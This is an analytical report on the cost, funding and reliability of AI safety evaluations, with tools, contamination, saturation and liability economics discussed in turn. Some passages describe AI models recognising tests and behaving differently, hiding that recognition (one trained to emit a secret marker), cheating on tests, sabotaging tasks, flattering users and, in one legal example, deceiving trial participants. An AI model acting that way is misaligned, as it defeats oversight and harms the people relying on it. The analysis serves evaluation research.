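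Many of the tests began as code that researchers published with a paper and then stopped maintaining. Teams of five to ten volunteer engineers spend five weeks converting such tests. Abbas and colleagues report that the volunteers check a converted test by running leading models on part of it and investigating if the scores differ from the published ones by more than 5%. Scores differ this much fairly often because papers leave out details such as the exact model settings. To save money, the volunteers often check only a random part of a test, spending at most $100, so they can miss rare faults.

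Inspect also needs supporting infrastructure. A serious tester needs somewhere safe to run a model's programs, a way to control and record its own use of other companies' models, and enough computing power to host large models. UK AISI says that every team used to develop much of this from scratch. In June 2026, it published a playbook describing its methods and infrastructure, along with the code it could release. The same month, it released RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

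### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test how models behave rather than what they can do. In Petri, an "auditor" model reads a short instruction, invents a situation and holds a conversation with the target model. A "judge" model then scores the conversation. One built-in instruction checks whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 such instructions and 38 qualities that the judge scores from 1 to 10, including whether the target seems to have detected that it is being tested.

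Anthropic has updated Petri twice in 2026. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. The third version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use, so the model is less likely to recognize the test. With that version, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. A developer is more likely to accept a test that no rival controls. The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance* lists Petri's licence as MIT.

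Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher describes, such as sabotaging a task. One AI agent works out what to look for, another invents situations that might provoke the behaviour, and a third plays the user and simulates any tools. A judge model then scores the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that they built test suites for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. Writing such tests by hand would take much longer.

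To check Bloom, they instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished these models from the normal versions in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model already promoted itself about as much. They also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a correlation of 0.86.

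Forty conversations is a small sample, and a rival could reasonably object to the choice of judge. In the published comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the situations and graded the answers, and Anthropic found that its own models did best overall. The human scores suggest that the judge was fairly accurate, but they don't rule out some bias towards Anthropic's models. Users can choose a different judge, but it may be less accurate, because Gupta and colleagues refined Bloom in response to mistakes made by Claude judges.

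Bloom also can't replace the break-in test, because its judge only reads a conversation. Gupta and colleagues say it is a poor way to check whether code works or whether a model really finished a task. Someone still has to build tasks with correct answers to test for dangerous abilities.

### AILuminate and HELM Safety

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons is an industry association with more than 125 members and affiliates, including companies, universities and nonprofits. According to MLCommons, the benchmark has over 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them public for practice and half secret for the official test. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that outside suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test required, to fill both halves. A specialized set of models judges the answers. insideHPC's *MLCommons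 Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that MLCommons worked on the French version with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency.

AILuminate is only partly free to use. MLCommons' *Technical Users* offers 1,200 demonstration prompts under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. Developers can use the larger practice test internally, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing results from anything except the official test. This stops developers from advertising the best of their practice scores, but it also stops C from using the practice test to prove its safety to customers.

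HELM Safety, from Stanford University, takes a simpler approach. It runs leading models on five existing public tests, including HarmBench (harmful requests) and BBQ (social bias), and publishes the scores side by side. The software has an Apache 2.0 licence. If Stanford includes a developer's model, the developer gets a comparison with its rivals without doing any work.

| Tool | Who built or paid for it | What it does | Users | Licence |
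|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK government | Runs and scores tests | METR, Apollo Research, government institutes | MIT |
| Inspect Evals | UK government, Open Philanthropy, volunteers | Supplies over 200 finished tests | UK and US institutes, METR | MIT |
| Petri | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Searches for bad behaviour | Anthropic, UK AISI | MIT |
| Bloom | Anthropic | Measures one behaviour in depth | Anthropic, outside researchers | Open source |
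| AILuminate | MLCommons and its partners | Tests answers to hazardous prompts | Developers and buyers of chatbots | Creative Commons for the demonstration prompts only |
| HELM Safety | Stanford University | Compares models on five public tests | Researchers | Apache 2.0 |

### What testing costs

Running a finished test usually costs little for a large developer. The best published figures are for tests of ordinary abilities, but tests of AI agents for dangerous abilities work in much the same way. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, at several hundred dollars. A related test that includes images cost more than $1,000 to run on two of three leading models, and over $2,200 on the most expensive one. One run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether AI can do AI research, costs over $300 for model use and about $360 for other computing.

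A developer needs dozens of runs while it improves a model. If C ran 20 test suites 40 times each at $2,200 a run, it would pay $1.76 million, or 0.44% of its revenue. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost depends on the test, the model and the software that lets the model act. Elicitation adds to the cost because giving a model more time and attempts uses more computing.

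Petri's users pay for three models instead of one. Running the full set of instructions can produce about 5,100 turns of conversation and takes a few hours. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually uses the most computing because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Users can save money by shortening the conversations, but choosing a weak judge isn't worth the savings because its errors can be larger than the real differences between the models being tested.

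Experts cost more. If a biology test has 300 questions and a specialist takes five hours to write and check each one, the questions would cost $225,000 at $150 an hour. The score also means little without a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from 2024, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, those attempts would cost about $57,000.

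Trials with human participants cost even more. To test whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers give one group the model and another only the internet. With 60 people working 100 hours each at $50 an hour, wages alone come to $300,000. The developer may have to repeat the trial for each much stronger model. Because of costs like these, most of the $40 million in the example is spent on people, and a finished test is worth far more than the computing needed to run it.

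AI is making some of the human work cheaper. Bloom writes test scenarios, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for faults in existing tests. The agent costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks. If such methods keep improving, the $40 million will fall even without a subsidy, though experts will still have to check the tests for the most serious dangers.

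### Why developers build too few tests

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published test suite comes close, since competing developers can all run it at the same time, but its tests become less informative once models have learned the answers.

If a law required the full programme, the three developers would spend $120 million a year building three similar sets of tests. A government or charity could build one good set for $40 million and save $80 million overall. The developers could share the cost themselves, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

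Tests that no law requires may never get built. Suppose a new set of biology tests costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to A, $4 million to B and $1 million to C. The tests are worth $11 million to the three together, but none of them would pay $10 million alone. A could build the tests and sell access, but B may distrust a rival's tests or hold out for a lower price. The developers also don't count the tests' value to the public, which would bear most of the harm from an undetected danger.

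Even governments leave one another to pay for shared evaluation tools. When Inspect Evals appealed for $50,000 in September 2025, it had users at the UK institute, CAISI in the United States and METR. CAISI had based its own version of a hacking test on the project's public copy, but the project's main funder was the UK institute. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* explains that the team had asked the UK institute for enough money to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff instead of 1.5, but got enough for only 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement.

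Because of the shortage, users had to repeat work. Staff at the two government institutes told Arcadia Impact that they did not fully trust the tests and had to check them themselves. Some tests crashed, and others gave wrong results without warning, for instance when a model found a way to cheat. Updates to other software could also break a test. A funder that pays to build a test therefore has to keep paying to maintain it, though the amounts are small. Private donors soon covered the $50,000, and one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, said a large funder should give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

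Larger sums have gone into new tests. In 2024, the Audacious Project, which brings donors together, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous abilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and charities set up in late 2023, partly to pay for standardized, independent tests. Both amounts cover several years, whereas the example assumes that one developer spends $40 million every year. Today's free tools therefore probably replace only part of a full testing programme.

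### Free tests, cash or a government tester

A government with $40 million a year could give developers money instead of tests. The table compares the choices if a law requires the full programme. It assumes that the government's tests are as good as the developers' own.

| Use of the $40 million | A and B each pay | C pays | C's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $500 million | $108 million | 27% |
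| Free tests for everyone | $460 million | $68 million | 17% |
| Equal cash payments to all three | $487 million | $95 million | 24% |
| Cash for C only | $500 million | $68 million | 17% |

Free tests save the developers three times what they cost the government, while cash saves them only what the government pays out. Giving cash to C would help C as much as free tests would, but A and B would get nothing. A government might prefer that because A and B are rich, but letting them use the tests too costs almost nothing.

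Cash is better for costs that a common tool can't cover, such as elicitation and computing. A government could pay half of a developer's spending on these, which would encourage the developer to do more. Unlike publishing a test, this would require the government to check that the money was spent on safety, because companies have a strong incentive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety testing.

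A government institute could also test the models itself. It would use the same elicitation methods on A, B and C, so the results would be easier to compare, and it could keep the tests secret. If testing each model cost $3 million in staff time and computing, the institute would need $49 million a year instead of $40 million. The developers could not leave all testing to the institute, because they need results many times during training and an outside institute may see a model only shortly before release. The best arrangement is probably a free set of tests for use during development and a secret set that the institute runs at the end.

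### Whether free tests lead to more testing

Developers publish few results from free safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which public tests the makers of seven leading models had reported. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability tests, but only five on nine tests of safety and related qualities. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and no other model had more than one.

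Developers report capability scores more often than safety scores because customers compare capability scores, while safety scores win few customers. Price can't explain the difference. Nearly all leading developers report capability tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which cost hundreds of dollars to run, yet several of the neglected safety tests consist of simple questions that cost less. Most of the neglected tests had also been public since 2024.

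This evidence has limits, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Developers also run their own safety tests but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. Some may have run the public tests and found them too easy to be informative. All seven models are about a year old, and newer reports may differ.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documents that developers publish alongside open-weight models. Whether a document discussed safety depended more on which company wrote it than on how popular the model was. Many contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. These findings also suggest that a lack of free tests is not the main obstacle. If it were, the companies' documents should be more alike, since they can all download the same tests.

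Free tools have clearly increased testing by organizations that already wanted to test. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and says the UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research. With Inspect, Apollo Research could spend its engineers' time on new tests instead of software. But these organizations resemble A, and there is little sign yet that free tools have turned a company like B into a careful one.

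B has a further reason to avoid even a free test. If the test shows that its model is dangerous, B must either pay for safeguards, which the free test does not make any cheaper, or release a model it knows to be unsafe. Anthropic faced a similar incentive under its old safety policy.

Some companies want to test but lack the means. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 59% cited knowledge gaps as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, and 48% cited budgets. Most of these businesses use AI rather than build it, so the figures apply only loosely to C. Still, they suggest that instructions such as the UK institute's playbook may help small companies as much as the tests themselves.

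### The free tools together in the example

If a charity supplies both the tests and the guard model, and the law requires the full programme, B pays the same as A throughout.

| | A pays | A's burden | C pays | C's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free tools | $500 million | 2.5% | $108 million | 27% |
| Free guard | $480 million | 2.4% | $88 million | 22% |
| Free tests | $460 million | 2.3% | $68 million | 17% |
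| Both | $440 million | 2.2% | $48 million | 12% |

Together, the two tools cut C's costs by more than half and A's by only 12%. C's burden is still about five and a half times A's, because $40 million of its remaining $48 million goes to staff and audits. C would also save less than this in practice. If it spends $10 million a year on elicitation and adapting the tests, and $3 million on adapting the guard, its costs rise to $61 million, or 15% of its revenue.

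Without the law, A pays $440 million and B still pays nothing, so A keeps 88% of its original disadvantage. The charity spends $60 million a year on the two tools, but only A saves money, because only A runs the programme. The effect is the same as giving A the $60 million directly. With the law in place, the same spending saves the three developers $180 million in total.

Free tests would also make it easier for lawmakers to set a capability threshold for which models a law covers. C would no longer have to spend 10% of its revenue building tests to find out whether the law covered its model. If it could run a free set for $1.76 million, as estimated earlier, it would spend less than 0.5% of its revenue.

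## Keeping shared tests informative

Once customers and regulators judge every developer by the same public test, a high score is valuable in itself, and developers can often raise it without making their models safer. Some models also behave better when they recognize a test. A test can therefore become useless even if its questions stay the same.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published tests. When test items get into the training data, which is called contamination, a model can recall the answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a set of training examples for refusals that turned out to contain 37 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The paper attributes the overlap to shared public sources and excludes the 37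 prompts from its test.

A contaminated model may write out test items that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and once reproduced a typo from the original. It leaked 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's model leaked 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

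When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, so its true level lies between the two averages.

A finished model's output can also show knowledge of a test. Terminal-Bench gives an AI agent a task and then runs checks that the agent cannot see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden checks in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. In a task about harmonizing a melody, it listed the pitch ranges that the checks required for each voice. A musician might have guessed those ranges, but the model also kept following a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it. Its Terminal-Bench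 4.0 score, which nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5's, therefore probably overstates its ability.

### Tuning to the score

A developer can raise its model's score by training on items similar to those in the test, without using the test items themselves. Evaluators can notice this when the score drops on new or altered items. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 public programming tasks, but only 68.0% after researchers made small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder.

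Guard models show the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the larger Qwen3Guard was right on 91% of prompts from public tests but on only 34% of new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but the guard that did best on them lost only about six points. A small developer that chose Qwen3Guard for its public scores could get much weaker protection than it expected.

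Narrow safety training can make a model less safe on other tests. *PsychoSafe* trained a model on its own collection of requests, and the model then refused 17% of the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, down from 59% before the training.

Some scoring rules also reward a model for giving the same answer every time. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model answering "unsafe" every time would get an F1 score of 69%, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they compared. Similarly, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Evaluators can prevent this by including harmless items and reporting errors on harmful and harmless items separately.

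### Scores near the ceiling

A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the highest result anyone has achieved and their differences are too small to be reliable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with an index,

S = e^(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test with 400 items, S is 0.93. With 10,000 items the uncertainty is smaller and S is 0.70.

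By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used tests had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high. That result depends heavily on their choice to use the square root of the number of items, so that 400 items count as 20 and very large tests don't dominate. If all 400 counted, S in the example would be only 0.24. Counting every item would move most of the 60 tests into a different saturation band, but it would hardly change which ones look most saturated.

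Tests of safety tools have also become saturated. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared guard models on ten public test sets and concluded that the sets could barely distinguish between the strong models any more.

A regulator that only needs to know whether a model passes can still use a saturated test, as a brake test is useful even if nearly every car passes it. But the regulator has to know that the models pass because they are safe, and new test items are the best way to check.

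### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators usually detect test recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This method is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

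Some test results have already become unusable because models recognized the tests. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of a set of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognized them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge another frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

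The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains that when Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues also cite experiments on open-weight models in which adding or removing mentions of tests hardly changed the answers.

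To study silent recognition, researchers trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, but none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

Evaluators can also look for odd patterns of answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each test item from the answers of up to 192 models. With these estimates, evaluators can spot a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers told some models to be unusually cautious on only part of a test. Their method caught at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary models. A model that is extra cautious on every item would escape this check unless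 the evaluator had earlier results for comparison.

### The safetywashing study

Even a safety test that nobody has leaked or tuned for may mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by combining the scores of 26 chat models of the time on a dozen capability tests into one capability score, using the combination that best captured the differences between the models. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

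| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| HarmBench with automated attacks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
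| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers warned that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they called safetywashing, and asked the makers of new safety tests to publish each test's correlation with capability.

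When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, a good score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work. The test can still have value, because a more capable model may really be more truthful. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

Later studies partly confirm these results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report, was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation with capability of only about 0.10. The correlation can also depend on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation with general knowledge of 0.71 when they counted both misses and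 false alarms, but 0.16 when they counted only false alarms.

The newer work also shows that safety tests often disagree with one another. Desai and colleagues compared tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content, and found that tests of the same kind often ranked the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports contradictory rankings in tests of agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strictness in refusing and truthfulness were almost unrelated. These may be separate qualities that no single safety score can capture. When tests disagree, a developer can run several and publish the most flattering result.

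### What a bad test costs the careful developer

Suppose a law requires A and B to pass a shared safety test, and passing it honestly takes the full $500 million programme. If A runs the programme but B passes by spending $2 million on training examples that resemble the test, A's disadvantage is $498 million, almost as large as with no law. A may also lose customers who want a careful developer, because B's score looks just as good.

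A test that mainly tracks capability is even worse for A, because B can spend the money it saves on a more capable model, which will raise its safety score.

Safeguards can also lower a careful developer's scores on capability tests. When independent evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's paid service for developers, it refused prompts that its safeguards flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators could count these refusals as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Counting refusals as failures is defensible, since customers get no answer either, but evaluators should report them separately from wrong answers.

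### Remedies and their prices

The 300-question biology test from the earlier example cost $225,000 to write. The table shows the cost of four ways to protect it, assuming that a specialist takes one hour, at $150, to alter a question and that each member of the security staff costs $400,000 a year.

| Remedy | Extra price | Likely payer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, secret set of 300 questions | $225,000 once, plus the cost of running it | Government or industry body | Outsiders can't check the questions |
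| Replacing a third of both sets every year | $150,000 a year | Whoever maintains the test | Scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Altered versions of 300 questions | $45,000 each time | Whoever maintains the test | Developers may learn to expect the changes |
| Restricted access, with two staff to vet users | $800,000 a year | Government | Small developers may struggle to get access |

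Some tests, such as AILuminate, already use secret question sets, but secrecy isn't enough. Akhtar and colleagues found private tests no less saturated than public ones, though they sampled only four private tests. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers can still make many private attempts and publish the best. If a model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts raise this to 67%, so the body that runs the test should limit the number of attempts. It should also run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, because otherwise the developer can record the questions.

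Renewing tests regularly works best where new material is plentiful. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds private tests from recent research papers and proposes to publish them once they expire. Safety evaluators lack such a steady supply, but they could build new test items from recent attacks and incidents.

Shorter tests would make secret questions last longer because each run would expose far fewer of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each question based on the model's previous answers, and on several tests about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score. This cut the cost of running those tests by 97% to 99%. However, the evaluator first needs answers from many other models to know how difficult each question is.

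AI can write new tests even more cheaply. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer had a model write 2,590 groups of safety prompts, added 1,277 public items, and fixed the set before testing so that every model got the same prompts. Experts would still have to check the prompts, and an outside body should generate the official version, because a developer could write itself an easy test.

Guarding test questions on dangerous subjects may cost more than writing them. One government institute could spread that cost by using the same staff to guard tests on many subjects. It would have to offer C and A access on the same terms, or restricted tests would become another advantage for large companies.

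Even with these remedies, a model may recognize that it is being tested, because a new or secret question can still look artificial. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators meaningful access, and strengthening safeguards after release. Evaluators could also compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, but they would need the developer's records.

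Most of these measures are cheap compared with the disadvantage they prevent. For 20 tests like the biology one, secret sets would cost $4.5 million once, and renewal would cost $3 million a year. If the developers paid for renewal through a levy on revenue, A and B would each pay about $1.5 million a year and C about $30,000. Tests in which agents carry out long tasks would cost more, but even at ten times the price, renewal would cost a small fraction of $498 million.

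### Openness and secrecy

Public tests save developers money and also let outsiders find faults in the tests. Wang and colleagues could expose the flaw in R-Judge's scoring because its records and scoring rule were public. Faults of this kind are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. If a secret test contained a wrong answer, C might fail because of it and be unable to prove the mistake.

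The scoring rules and code can be public even when the questions are secret. The body that runs the test could release old questions once it has replaced them, so outsiders can check its work. Independent reviewers could inspect the current questions and hear appeals from developers that fail. Questions on subjects such as biological weapons should stay secret even after they are replaced, because correct answers could still help an attacker years later. Only vetted reviewers should see them, even though this means less public scrutiny.

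## Using liability to make each developer pay for its own risk

A developer can meet a minimum standard without becoming any safer if it trains its model to pass the shared safety test. Liability still makes it pay for the harm its models do. Developers under the same standard have the same duties, but what each pays in liability depends on the damage its own models do, so a careless developer can expect to pay more.

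### Care plus expected damages

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the total cost of a risky activity as

x + p(x)h,

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. Society does best when this sum is as small as possible.

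Under strict liability, a developer bears both the cost of taking care and the expected cost of the harm it causes, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, a developer avoids damages by taking the care that courts require, called due care. If courts set due care at the best level for society, developers choose that level too, because falling short would cost them more.

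Suppose a developer with no safety programme has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage, and the full programme cuts that chance to 0.5%. The programme prevents an average of $750 million of harm a year, which is more than the $500 million it costs A. The table shows what A and B can expect to pay each year for care and damages combined, if both can afford to pay $50 billion.

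| Rule | A, with the programme | B, without it | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $500 million | $0 | $500 million worse |
| Negligence | $500 million | $1,000 million | $500 million better |
| Strict liability | $750 million | $1,000 million | $250 million better |

A law requiring the programme would only make the two companies' costs equal. Liability gives A, which runs the programme, lower expected costs than B, and B can lower its own by running the programme too.

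These are averages, however, and B pays only if a catastrophe happens. In any year without one, B has $500 million more to spend than A, and it has a 94% chance of getting through three years without one. If its managers think mainly about the next few years, liability will deter them much less than the table suggests. The race weakens the deterrent further. If skipping safety work gave B the 10% better model from the earlier example, worth $2.4 billion, B would probably accept the extra liability.

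### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, victims bear the harm that careful developers cause. Even with its programme, A causes an average of $250 million of harm a year, and under this rule A pays for none of that harm. Shavell points out that the product's price then excludes this harm, so people buy more of a dangerous product than they would if the price included it.

Negligence also gives developers little reason to go beyond accepted practice. Suppose A's researchers think of a new safeguard that costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3%. It would prevent $100 million of harm a year, so A would adopt it under strict liability. Under negligence, A would spend $50 million and save nothing unless courts already expected the safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument for strict liability in *Tort Law Should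 Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He emphasizes that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so developers need a reason to look for new precautions.

Courts need more information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability. Under negligence, they have to decide how much care a developer should have taken and how much it did take, whereas under strict liability they have to establish only the harm and its cause. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of a longer article, explains that victims suing for negligence would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Under current American law, not building the system doesn't count as one.

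The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, considers this an impossible burden because only a few companies have access to the evidence. Its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm because their work is ultra-hazardous. Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as using explosives.

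Negligence has the advantage of giving developers a stronger incentive to be careful. B would save $500 million a year by becoming careful under negligence, but only $250 million under strict liability. The difference matters most for companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

### Developers that cannot pay

C has only $1 billion to lose. For such a company, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, replaces the harm h with whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets y:

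x + p(x) min(y, h).

If C's models are as dangerous as A's and C runs the programme, it pays $108 million and has a 0.5% chance of losing its $1 billion, for an expected total of $113 million a year. Without the programme, C expects to lose $20 million a year. C therefore saves $93 million a year by skipping a programme that would prevent $750 million of harm.

The problem is milder under negligence because a developer that takes due care avoids all liability, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves. The table shows how much each developer must have at stake before taking care becomes the cheaper choice.

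| Developer | Cost of the programme | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | $500 million | $33 billion | $25 billion |
| C | $108 million | $7.2 billion | $5.4 billion |

C falls far short under both rules. A rich developer can also make itself judgment-proof by moving its most dangerous research into a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers can respond with vicarious liability, which makes the parent company or whoever else controls the subsidiary pay for the harm.

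### Compulsory insurance

A government could require every developer to carry insurance. If insurers can see how careful each developer is and set premiums equal to the expected harm, $50 billion of cover would cost A $250 million a year and B $1 billion. B would then pay for its carelessness every year instead of only after a catastrophe, so it could no longer rely on going a few years without one.

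For C, the same rule is close to a ban. A careful C would pay $250 million for insurance on top of its $108 million programme, for a total of $358 million, or 90% of its revenue. A careless C would have to pay $1 billion, which is more than its revenue.

A lower requirement can still encourage care. Shavell finds that the best level may be well below the full harm, since requiring full cover can shut out companies whose work is worth its risks. If C had to hold $8 billion in assets and insurance combined, it could expect to pay $148 million a year when careful and $160 million when careless. Care would be slightly cheaper, and C's burden would be 37%. But the victims of a $50 billion catastrophe would not be compensated for the other $42 billion.

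This depends on whether insurers can observe how A and B differ. If they couldn't and charged both $625 million, A would pay $1,125 million including its programme, again $500 million more than B. Shavell finds that requiring companies to hold assets may then be better than requiring insurance, because an insured company has less of its own money at stake. Insurers could also rely on safety audits, but they would undercharge B if an audit missed deliberate concealment.

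Commercial insurance covers far less than $50 billion. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Specialist insurers sell separate policies, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses against customer lawsuits over chatbot mistakes. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one source said the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.6% of the damage in the example.

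The United States dealt with a similar shortage for nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators must carry insurance up to a limit and owe nothing beyond it, so the public bears the risk of a larger accident. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested the act as a model for AI. Weil objects that a limit removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents. The example supports his objection, because with a $10 billion limit A would expect to pay $550 million a year and a careless B only $200 million. A limit therefore makes sense only alongside strict safety rules, which nuclear operators must follow. Weil doubts that anyone could write such rules for AI yet.

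### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would bankrupt any company and its insurers, or leave no courts to hear the case. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A court would add punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' losses) to cover the larger risk.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. A court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

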